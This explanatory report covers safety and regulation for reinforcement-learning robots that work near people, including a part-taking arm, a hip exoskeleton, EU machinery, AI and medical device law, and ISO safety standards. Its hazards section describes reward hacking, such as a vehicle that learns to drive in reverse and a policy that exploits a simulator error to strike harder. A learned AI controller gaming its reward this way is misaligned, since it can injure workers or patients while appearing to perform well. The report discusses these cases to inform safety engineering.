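# Trustworthy reinforcement learning for robots that work with people in factories and healthcare

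## Reinforcement learning in robots near people, and what trustworthy means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a reward, a number calculated with a formula its designers wrote, and training adjusts the program to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers use RL for robot movements that are hard to write down in advance, such as walking on slippery ground. The drawback is that nobody specifies what the robot will do in each situation. An odd movement by a robot behind a fence may only spoil a product, but a robot that touches a worker's hand or moves a patient's hip can injure someone, so its makers have to show beforehand that the learned behaviour is acceptable.

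### An arm that takes parts from a hand

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the palm, so the researchers define safety as a limit on how hard it presses.

At each moment the arm's software receives the state, which is nine numbers giving the position of the gripper, the position of the hand and the velocity of the gripper, each in three dimensions. The software then outputs an action, here a short step in some direction, which ordinary control software turns into joint movements. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy. Here the policy is a neural network with two layers of 256 units, or roughly 70,000 adjustable numbers. An engineer could not learn anything about how the arm will approach a hand by inspecting these numbers one by one.

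The reward has four parts. In the first, the policy loses points in proportion to the gripper's distance from the hand and gains 500 points on contact. The second favours gentle contact over hard. The other two discourage abrupt changes between steps and encourage long steps far from the hand and short ones close to it. An attempt ends when the gripper has the object, or after 150 time steps.

Training aims at the sum of rewards over the whole attempt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, give the standard formula, in which the best policy is the one that maximises

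E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Mulkana's team set γ to 0.99, so a reward 150 steps away counts for about 22 per cent of an immediate one. E is the expected value, an average over all the ways an attempt might go.

At first the network's numbers are random, so the robot's movements are too. The training algorithm records what followed each action, fits a second network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It also keeps some randomness in the policy so that the robot still tries new movements. Some of these movements are hard blows, so *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) separates safe exploration, which concerns harm during learning, from safe execution, which concerns harm afterwards. The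 Glasgow group kept exploration away from people by training in a physics simulator, where a flat plate weighing half a kilogram represented the hand. They then copied the trained network to a real arm and added a safety layer, separate software that checks each action and replaces any it cannot verify as safe.

A simulator never matches the world exactly, and engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap. In 30 reaching trials on the real arm, only half ended within a centimetre of the target, and the vertical error averaged 4.2 centimetres. Mulkana and colleagues attribute the errors to differences in friction, motor delay and contact, but also to the safety layer, which damps corrections near the target. The errors therefore do not measure the sim-to-real gap alone. Some participants quietly moved their hands a little to help complete the pickup.

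*ReinforceGen* (2025), a study of an arm handling objects on its own, offers a simpler measure, the success rate on the real robot divided by the success rate in simulation. This ratio is useful for comparing methods, but it is not enough near people, because two robots can succeed equally often while pressing on a hand with very different force.

### An exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk

In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied RL to a powered hip exoskeleton, a 3.2-kilogram device with motors that push the wearer's thighs. A sensor on each thigh measures the thigh's angle and how fast that angle is changing. The same controller handles walking, running and climbing stairs, computing the assisting torque 100 times a second from the current readings and those of the previous three time steps.

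An exoskeleton acts on the body all the time, unlike the arm, which touches a person for a moment. Because the body responds, the simulator had to include a person. Luo's team built a human model with 208 muscles that learned to move while the exoskeleton learned to assist. The reward favours low muscle effort, balance, smooth assistance and movement close to recorded human motion. Training took just under eight hours on one graphics processor.

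To keep the policy from depending on one simulator's settings, the researchers used domain randomisation, drawing new values in every simulated attempt for properties such as the device's mass, friction, sensor delay and the wearer's muscle strength. In tests on real people, the controller reduced the energy they used in all three activities. However, the simulated person was 170 centimetres tall and weighed 72 kilograms, and the recorded motion came from one representative subject. Clinics might want the controller for people with gait impairments or amputations, but Luo and colleagues state that it is not directly applicable to them.

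### Programs, demonstrations and rewards

Most industrial robots do not learn. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* that engineers usually teach a robot a fixed sequence of positions and actions, which it replays with little feedback from its surroundings. An engineer can read the program and know where the arm will go. This method works when parts arrive in the same place and shape, but it fails with soft cables or parts that lie at random angles.

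Imitation learning replaces the written sequence with examples. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot, and a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. RL needs no examples, only a formula that scores the result. The policy can therefore discover movements that no engineer thought of, which makes RL attractive but also creates the safety problem. If a demonstrator handles a colleague's hand gently, the network learns some of that gentleness without anyone having to define it. An RL policy is trained without regard to force if the designer leaves force out of the reward.

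In practice, developers combine these methods. *ReinforceGen* started from ten human demonstrations and improved the resulting skills with RL. It reached 70 per cent success on a real arm, which the paper reports as a 2.8-fold improvement over its imitation baseline. When a supplier calls a robot "AI-trained", it is worth asking which parts learned from examples, which learned from reward, and which an engineer programmed.

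### Where these robots work today

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) grade applications on six levels. Level 0 is simulation only, levels 1 and 2 are laboratory tests, level 3 is confined real-world conditions, level 4 is diverse real-world conditions, and level 5 is a commercial product. Four-legged robots have advanced furthest on this scale. Several manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, report using RL to control walking in robots for industrial inspection, delivery and rescue. These robots may well pass people, but their policies learned to keep the robot upright, which is a different skill from touching someone safely.

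RL in factories is at an earlier stage. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, moved policies for robots that serve production machines from simulation to real mobile robots, but disabled the robots' arms during the experiments. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes RL on real hardware for pushing industrial connectors together with 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of clearance. Its limits on contact force apply to the robot pressing on a connector, not on a person.

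The learned robots that recently worked on factory floors used methods other than RL. Kim's group, all employees of the Korean robot maker Neuromeka, ran a two-armed robot without a fence on the company's own motor production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. Workers walked up to load and unload it, and the robot slowed or paused as they approached. It combined taught motions with skills learned from demonstrations and from images. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes work at a Siemens factory in Germany, where engineers fine-tuned a large pretrained policy that maps images and instructions to movements, using 2,535 episodes recorded at the site. Kim and colleagues say that learning-based control in general is still mostly limited to laboratory demonstrations.

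Healthcare looks similar. In *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Bilateral Skill Transfer Control of Soft Exoskeleton*, ten patients with paralysis on one side of the body walked on a treadmill in a soft exoskeleton that ran an RL algorithm. Hao Su, who directed the hip exoskeleton project, says in University of Michigan Robotics' *simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* that his group is in the early stages of testing the method with older adults and people with neurological conditions such as cerebral palsy. The part-taking arm, tested with twelve healthy volunteers and five objects, is at level 1 or 2 on Tang and colleagues' scale.

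### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. A worker may trust a dangerous robot because nothing has gone wrong so far, or distrust a safe one because it moves strangely. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) note that people gain and lose trust over time. They call a system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones, and they argue that nobody can demonstrate this without first writing a specification, a definite description of what the system must do. A survey of how comfortable workers feel beside a robot measures trust, so it cannot replace a force measurement. Trust still matters, because a nervous worker may snatch a hand away at the wrong moment.

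What the specification should contain is less settled. Xu's survey divides trustworthy RL into three parts. Robustness means performing well despite uncertainty or interference, safety means keeping severe costs within limits, and generalisability means coping with situations that training did not include. For the part-taking arm, a camera that places the hand three centimetres too far left tests robustness, a cap on contact force belongs to safety, and a worker who starts wearing gloves tests generalisability. Robustness has an exact form:

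max over π of min over U of J(π, U)

J is the expected total reward, and U is whatever is uncertain, such as sensor readings, motor responses or the weight of the hand. The aim is to find the policy π that gives the highest J when U takes its worst value within an agreed range. The choice of range is crucial, because a policy that withstands three centimetres of camera error may fail at six.

Xu and colleagues take human preferences and the setting as given, so they mostly leave out the person who watches the robot and may have to intervene. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) keep the same three parts, safety, robustness and generalisability, and add transparency, by which they mean that people can interpret and audit the system well enough to oversee it. They turn these four parts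 into 17 questions for developers to answer with evidence. Ten questions concern safety, seven robustness, six generalisability and four transparency, and some concern more than one.

When a robot works beside a worker or on a patient, safety usually depends partly on transparency, because someone must know when to reach in, when to hold still and when to press stop. If a robot's safety never depends on what a person does, transparency need not count as a separate part of trustworthiness, since explaining an action does not reduce the force of an impact. Dearstyne and colleagues concede that transparency is interwoven with safety, and list it separately to stress human-centred design. Transparency is also harder to achieve with deep RL than with older methods. Nowé (2024), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning*, describes deep RL's richer behaviour as coming with less transparency and explainability.

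The 17 questions also cover human takeover and automatic overrides. Three specialists applied the questions to small drones and ground vehicles. One marked the question about informing a human overseer as not applicable because nobody outside the training team would oversee the vehicles. That question would apply to a robot whose gripper could hit a person's hand.

Together, these sources support a working definition. A robot is trustworthy if, within stated operating conditions, its actions stay within limits on harm, even under disturbance, if the people who must act on its behaviour can understand it, and if they or an automatic device can stop or correct it. The operating conditions are the stated range of people, tasks, places and faults. They take the place of generalisability, because the robot must meet its limits across the whole range, including cases absent from training, and is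 not claimed to be trustworthy outside it. For the hip exoskeleton as tested, the range is able-bodied adults who walk, run or climb stairs. The definition applies to the whole robot, not the policy alone, since a safety layer may do much to keep the robot within its limits. It is narrower than Abeywickrama and colleagues' list, which also includes security, governance and ethics.

### Why a high average reward is not enough

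RL developers commonly report average reward, but a high average does not necessarily mean that a robot is good. The arm's reward formula shows why. With the weights that Mulkana and colleagues finally chose, and ignoring discounting and the small terms for distance, smoothness and approach, the reward for a contact with a force of F newtons is 500 + 2 × (50 − F) points. The researchers' safety limit is 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms, but each extra newton lowers the reward by two points both below and above that limit.

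Now take two invented policies and let each perform 100 handovers.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 20 N every time | 5 N in 99 handovers, 200 N in one |
| Average force | 20 N | 6.95 N |
| Average reward | 560 | 586.1 |
| Handovers above 50 N | 0 | 1 |

Policy B has the higher average reward and the lower average force, but once in a hundred handovers it hits the hand with four times the permitted force. The Glasgow simulations showed a similar pattern. Of five variants, the policy trained only to reach the hand earned the highest cumulative reward, but it exceeded 50 newtons in 52 per cent of runs.

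Average reward is also a poor measure of robustness. Suppose a third policy presses with 5 newtons, except that once in 1,000 handovers the camera gets the hand's position wrong and the arm strikes with 200 newtons. Its average reward drops from 590 to 589.61, which no developer would notice, and about nine in ten tests of 100 handovers would not include the fault.

The formula has no term for whether workers understand the robot, so a policy whose approach confuses every worker scores the same as one whose approach they can all predict. Stopping the robot lowers the average score, because an attempt that a worker halts before contact does not earn the 500-point bonus.

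## Find out which laws and standards apply

A manufacturer decides what its robot is for, and that decision largely determines the robot's legal classification. The manufacturer then has to work out whether the learned part of the robot performs a safety function, and whether an outside organisation must assess it before sale. It helps to do this before training starts, because moving a safety function out of a neural network is much easier at the design stage than in a finished robot.

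### The intended use decides the product law

In the EU, a robot arm that takes parts from a worker's hand is machinery, and so is a powered exoskeleton sold to help healthy people climb stairs at work. If the manufacturer sells the same exoskeleton to people who walk badly after a stroke, it becomes a medical device, even if its motors and policy are unchanged. This is because the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) covers products intended to treat, alleviate or compensate for an injury or disability. A cart that carries laundry in a hospital is still machinery because it has no medical purpose.

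Some robots fall under both EU machinery law and EU medical device law. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (Regulation 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation) does not apply to risks covered by more specific EU law. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to meet the machinery requirements where those are more specific. For a rehabilitation exoskeleton, device law therefore sets the procedure, and machinery law adds requirements on matters such as moving parts.

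It also helps to establish who the manufacturer is. Robot makers often sell an arm without a gripper or a task, so ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The company that adds the gripper, the camera and the learned policy normally becomes the manufacturer of the complete machine and has to assess it. The same applies to a factory that builds such a machine for its own use.

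### Whether the learned part performs a safety function

A safety function reduces a risk, and the risk rises if the function fails. Stopping the robot when a person comes too close is a safety function, but choosing a quick route to a box of screws is not.

If a conventional force monitor stops the part-taking arm at its limit of 50 newtons whatever the policy does, the monitor performs the safety function and the policy only performs the task. If the designers instead rely on the policy having learned to press gently, the policy performs the safety function. A safety layer that contains no learning may still get the position of the hand from a neural network that reads camera images. The network is then part of the safety function, because the layer's protection is only as good as the network.

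Under the Machinery Regulation, software that performs a safety function and is sold separately is a safety component. A company that sells robot makers a learned model for detecting people therefore has its own duties as a manufacturer.

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses a wider test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience, automates a task or improves performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that swings a heavy robot arm or pushes a patient's thigh may well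 be a safety component under the AI Act because a fault in it can injure someone, even though it has no protective purpose.

This alone does not make the policy "high-risk", the category that carries the Act's main duties. For AI in products, the product must also need a third-party assessment under one of the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I.

### When an outside body must assess a machine

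For most machinery, the manufacturer carries out the assessment itself, compiles the technical documentation and applies the CE marking. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes outside assessment compulsory for six categories, listed in Part A of its Annex I and summarised in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Four are familiar hardware, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function, and machinery that contains such systems.

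A notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority, carries out the assessment. If the learned safety system is built into a machine, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. For example, a notified body would examine the network that detects the worker's hand, and the manufacturer would assess the rest of the arm.

Conventional devices that detect people are in Part B of the annex. The manufacturer may assess these products itself if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission publishes the references of harmonised standards in the EU's Official Journal. According to the minutes in *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission said that if these standards arrive late, the manufacturer cannot legally avoid third-party assessment.

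### Whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving"

Developers usually freeze an RL policy after training, so it no longer changes on the robot. The Machinery Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether Part A covers a frozen policy that performs a safety function.

Two certifiers think that it does. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition that covers any machine-learning software operating on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during use. The institute's certification arm is a notified body, so this definition matters to manufacturers that apply there. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reaches the same conclusion and explicitly mentions reinforcement learning that is "frozen" after training. It argues that the unpredictability comes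 from the learned behaviour itself and remains after the learning ends.

The wording supports the narrower reading, since a network with fixed parameters does not evolve in any ordinary sense. The recitals of the Machinery Regulation, which explain its purpose, describe machines that learn to perform new actions, and risks that arise during a product's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, from a French technical reference work, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing to the words "machine learning" beside it.

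The purpose of Annex I, however, supports a broad reading that includes frozen policies. The Commission decides whether a category belongs in the annex based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Freezing a policy prevents its behaviour from drifting after sale, but an engineer still cannot interpret its learned parameters, and it may still react badly to a glove that never appeared in training. Both certifiers sell assessments and so gain from a broad reading, although that does not make their argument wrong.

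Official guidance on AI safety functions is unfinished. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of a new official guide on 5 November 2026, but that the drafting group had not yet agreed the text on these functions. The Commission told the expert group that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice, so the official guide will not be legally binding.

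Until there is a ruling, a manufacturer that relies on a frozen network for safety would do best to assume that Part A applies. Paying for an unnecessary certificate is better than selling a machine without a compulsory assessment. The manufacturer can avoid the question by giving every safety function to conventional hardware and software, and letting the policy act only within the limits they enforce. Many manufacturers seem to work this way already. At the same meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies said that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be in use in many machines. Notified bodies have therefore had few cases to learn from.

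### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed for machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under the laws in Section B, and the product law has to supply the requirements. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid the overlaps that could arise from applying both the Act and the machinery law to one machine.

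The duties are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The new text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 to 15, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risks, cautions that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

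The dispute over frozen policies also affects the 2028 requirements, because they will cover only high-risk AI. On the narrow reading, a machine with a frozen safety network needs no outside assessment under the machine-learning categories. Unless it needs one for another reason, its AI is not high-risk as part of a machine, and the 2028 requirements would not apply.

The old Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) governs machines that go on sale before 20 January 2027. From then on, the Machinery Regulation's existing health and safety requirements apply in full, with or without the delegated acts, and several already concern learning machines. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, Annex III requires a control system that keeps the machine within its defined task and movement space and lets people correct it at all times. Software-based safety systems must allow data about their safety decisions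 to be recorded. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in ways the manufacturer intends.

The new text also gives manufacturers a temporary shortcut. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, authorities will presume that a high-risk system that meets the AI Act's harmonised standards also meets the legal requirements those standards cover (a "presumption of conformity"). This helps little at present. IBF Solutions reports that the first such standard, EN 18286:2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, and it covers quality management. A manufacturer can use it to organise the work, but not to show that a robot arm withstands a camera error.

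A factory robot can still come under the AI Act's direct duties if, for example, its software also rates how well individual workers perform. That function may be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as worker management. Those duties apply from 2 December 2027.

### The status and scope of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper and the workspace. The 2025 edition also incorporates the earlier specification for collaborative robots, including its methods for keeping robots at a distance from people and limiting contact force. Part 2 is now more than 250 pages long, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

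Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity. The European Commission took about a year and a half to grant this status to the 2025 edition. A Court of Justice judgment of March 2024 on public access to standards had raised copyright problems for standards from ISO, and the listing was in doubt for some time. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed the edition on 7 September 2026.

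That listing is under the old directive and lasts only 135 days, because the same decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027. For an arm that goes on sale in February 2027 to get the same benefit, the standard needs a separate listing under the Machinery Regulation. Without one, the standard's engineering advice will be just as good, and a manufacturer can still use it as evidence, but will have to explain how following the standard satisfies the new law.

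ISO 10218-1 has a narrower scope than machinery law. It excludes medical and healthcare robots, prosthetics and other aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and robots that lift or carry people. It therefore covers an arm that takes screws from a factory worker's hand, but not the same arm taking instruments from a surgeon. The standard also excludes the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Engineers may still use its methods for an excluded robot, but they cannot claim that compliance with ISO 10218 shows that the robot is safe for patients.

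### Robots for patients in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A notified body must assess every device above class I and a few kinds of class I device. Software that drives a device is in the same class as that device, so the policy that controls an exoskeleton is in the exoskeleton's class.

An exoskeleton's class depends on what the manufacturer claims it does. A device that delivers energy to the body as therapy is in class IIa, or IIb if it may do so in a potentially hazardous way. A powered wheelchair is in class I because it only helps its user get about. A manufacturer that sells an exoskeleton purely as a walking aid might argue for class I on the same grounds, but the argument fails if the manufacturer also advertises that the device improves a patient's gait. An exoskeleton in class IIa or higher meets both conditions for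 a high-risk system under the AI Act if a failure of its policy could throw a patient off balance, because it needs a notified body and its failure endangers health.

Unlike machinery law, medical device law stayed in Section A when Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act, so the high-risk duties will apply directly to such devices. These duties now start on 2 August 2028. A device model already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The manufacturer goes through a single assessment, the device procedure, which includes the AI requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law and the other Section A laws already give equal protection.

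MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group of national device authorities, explains how terms in the two laws correspond. The "manufacturer" in device law is the "provider" in the AI Act. A hospital that uses the exoskeleton under its own authority is a "deployer" with its own duties.

This arrangement may change again, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices to Section B, where machinery is now. The proposal has no legal effect until Parliament and the Council adopt it, so a manufacturer should plan for direct AI Act duties in August 2028 and check the revision's progress before finalizing its assessment plan.

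### US device review and the IEC standards

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices under device law and has no separate approval for AI. It puts powered exoskeletons for weakened or paralysed legs in class II, the middle of three classes. Manufacturers usually apply through the 510(k) route, showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA also sets special controls for these exoskeletons, including clinical testing, software validation and training for users.

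A learned controller makes the comparison with an older device harder. If the older exoskeleton replays fixed walking patterns and the new one runs an RL policy, the manufacturer has to show that this difference raises no new kind of safety question, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. If no suitable older device exists, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, through which the FDA classifies new types of low- or moderate-risk devices. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. A hip exoskeleton sold without medical claims, such as one for healthy hikers, falls outside the FDA's exoskeleton category.

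ISO 10218 does not cover medical robots, but standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do. IEC 60601-1 sets general requirements for medical electrical equipment. IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment, and IEC 80601-2-78 adds them for robots that rehabilitate or assess patients, or compensate for or alleviate their impairments. A hip exoskeleton for stroke patients, for example, falls under IEC 80601-2-78. The European Commission has accepted the European version of IEC 60601-1, with its 2024 amendment, as a harmonised standard under the EU Medical Device Regulation. Acceptance of a general standard does not extend to the standards that build on it, so manufacturers have to check the status of the robot standards separately.

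### What Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the AI Act require

These articles apply directly to high-risk medical robots from August 2028, and the delegated acts must carry their content over to machinery. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital or factory, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and the circumstances that could make it perform worse. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people. The hip exoskeleton was trained with a simulated person 170 centimetres tall, so a clinic would need to know how it performs on someone of 150 or 195 centimetres. The instructions must describe technical means of explaining the output only where applicable, so Article 13 does not require an explanation of every action.

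Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override it, and stop it with a button or something similar. The stop must bring the system to a safe state, which is harder for an exoskeleton than for a robot arm. An arm can often stop safely by holding still, unless it has trapped someone's hand, but an exoskeleton that locks or goes limp mid-step may make its wearer fall.

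Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, its developers must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data for further learning.

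The three articles set no numerical requirements for robots, such as a maximum contact force, a minimum success rate or a number of tests. Article 15 leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. The 50-newton limit for the part-taking arm came from its researchers, not from the AI Act. A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own limits, using technical standards where they exist, and justify them based on the harm the robot could do.

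## Turn hazards into claims that can be tested

A manufacturer can set its own limits on harm by following the usual machine safety procedure. It first defines the robot's intended use and operating conditions. It then lists the hazards, rates how severe each one is and how often people are exposed to it, and assigns a safety function to control it. Finally, it writes a measurable claim about that function and names the evidence that would support the claim. RL adds hazards and makes the evidence harder to obtain.

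### Describe the use and look for unsafe actions

For an industrial version of the part-taking arm, the operating conditions might be that one standing adult holds a listed part on an open palm, bare or in a thin glove, with nothing beneath the hand, and that the camera locates the hand to within three centimetres. These conditions exclude a hand resting on a bench, because the arm could crush the hand against the bench instead of pushing it away. If workers are likely to rest their hands there anyway, the manufacturer has to cover that case or remove the bench.

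The description should also cover what the robot carries. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* recounts a 2018 accident in New Jersey, in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot was working as designed, but the safety system did not account for the robot's load.

In older methods of finding hazards, analysts ask how each of a machine's components might fail. This does not suit a neural network, whose parameters have no separate functions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), safety researcher Nancy Leveson's method, which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts ask what happens if the robot omits an action, performs it when it should not, performs it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

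If the arm never slows down before contact, or slows too late, it hits the palm. If it slows when no hand is present, it may hover until an impatient worker reaches in. If it speeds up again too soon, it may strike the palm while picking up the part.

Senczyszyn's team divides the robot's task into phases to keep the analysis manageable, and tests the whole policy in each. The arm's phases would be approach, contact and withdrawal. Withdrawal needs particular attention because the training attempts in *ContactRL* ended once the gripper had the object. The reward therefore does not account for a gripper that catches a glove and drags the worker's hand along.

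This kind of analysis takes time. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to do two STPA analyses, including one of an experimental artificial pancreas that uses RL to control insulin. Makers of medical robots can also use ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), which explains how to apply ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning.

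### Hazards that come from learning

**The reward omits something people care about.** A policy may then earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which may be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The developer should check whether the reward has a term for each hazard on the list. The part-taking arm's reward has a term for contact force, but none for a pinched finger or a movement that startles the worker.

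**The robot explores during training.** Exploration in a simulator does not injure anyone, but developers sometimes fine-tune the policy on the real robot afterwards. When they do, the training sessions need a separate hazard analysis with its own operating conditions. For the arm, the simplest condition is that nobody stands within reach.

**The simulator leaves out situations that occur in the world.** Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a simulated drone and then added wind while it flew around a tree. It succeeded in every run without wind, in 95 per cent at 4.5 metres per second, in 55 per cent at 9 and in 40 per cent at 18. They concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. Their results do not support this, because the drone was supposed to stay at least 25 centimetres from obstacles and came closer even in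 still air. The researchers changed the reward and added wind to the training, but did not report whether this helped.

**The policy exploits an error in the simulator.** Training favours whatever earns reward, so if an error makes a harmful movement earn more reward, the policy tends to learn it. Suppose the simulator underestimates the force when the gripper strikes the edge of the plate that represents the hand. The policy may learn to approach from that side, and it would then hit a real worker's hand harder than the simulator predicted. More tests in the same simulator cannot reveal this, because they contain the same error. The developer needs measurements on the real arm, or at least a second simulator that calculates contact differently. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an accurate simulator and cannot guarantee that it finds every hazard.

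### How reliable a safety function must be

ISO 13849-1, the basic standard for safety-related machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. The grade depends on how often the function may fail dangerously, meaning it would not protect someone when needed. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the permitted rates. The table adds the corresponding average time between failures and some defaults from ISO 10218-2:2025, as reported by IBF Solutions.

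| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours between failures | Default in ISO 10218-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 | |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million | Emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million | Protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million | |

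A person triggers the emergency stop, while a protective device, such as a sensor that detects someone approaching, triggers the protective stop. The reduced-speed function limits the robot to a set speed of no more than 250 millimetres per second. Even at that speed, a gripper travels 2.5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. At the highest dangerous failure rate that PL d allows, a fleet of 1,000 arms that each work 2,000 hours a year would have about two dangerous failures a year.

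Designers may depart from the defaults if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. For machines without defaults, ISO 13849-1 offers a risk graph, reproduced by Certifico, based on three questions. Is the likely injury slight and normally reversible, or serious? Is exposure rare or brief, or is it frequent or long? Can the person avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly at all?

Applied to the arm, the graph gives PL b for a bruised palm, because the injury is slight, exposure is frequent and the worker can pull away. For a crushed finger, which may never heal fully, it gives PL d, or PL e if the arm moves too fast for the worker to react. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from Germany's statutory accident insurers, speed alone can justify the stricter answer to the third question, as can a lack of space to escape or a hazard that is hard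 to perceive.

The standard also lets designers lower the required level by one if they can justify and document that a hazardous event is unlikely. The policy's success rate in simulation is not an adequate justification, because the safety function is there for cases in which the policy behaves differently than it did in simulation.

A performance level does not show whether the designers specified the right function. A force monitor set to 500 newtons instead of 50 could reach PL e and still let the arm break a finger. Designers therefore have to write down what triggers the function, what the machine must do, how quickly it must do it, what happens if the power fails and when the machine may restart. DGUV notes that they must review this specification before they start designing the control system.

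### Whether the policy may be the safety function

The most important design decision is whether to rely on the policy to prevent injury, or to rely on a separate component and accept that the policy will sometimes be wrong.

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today that AI should never decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker, mainly because nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in every situation. He concludes that a separate system with defined, verifiable logic has to stop the robot when the AI misreads its surroundings. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at the robot maker Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale's *Robot safety is a survival skill not a perk*.

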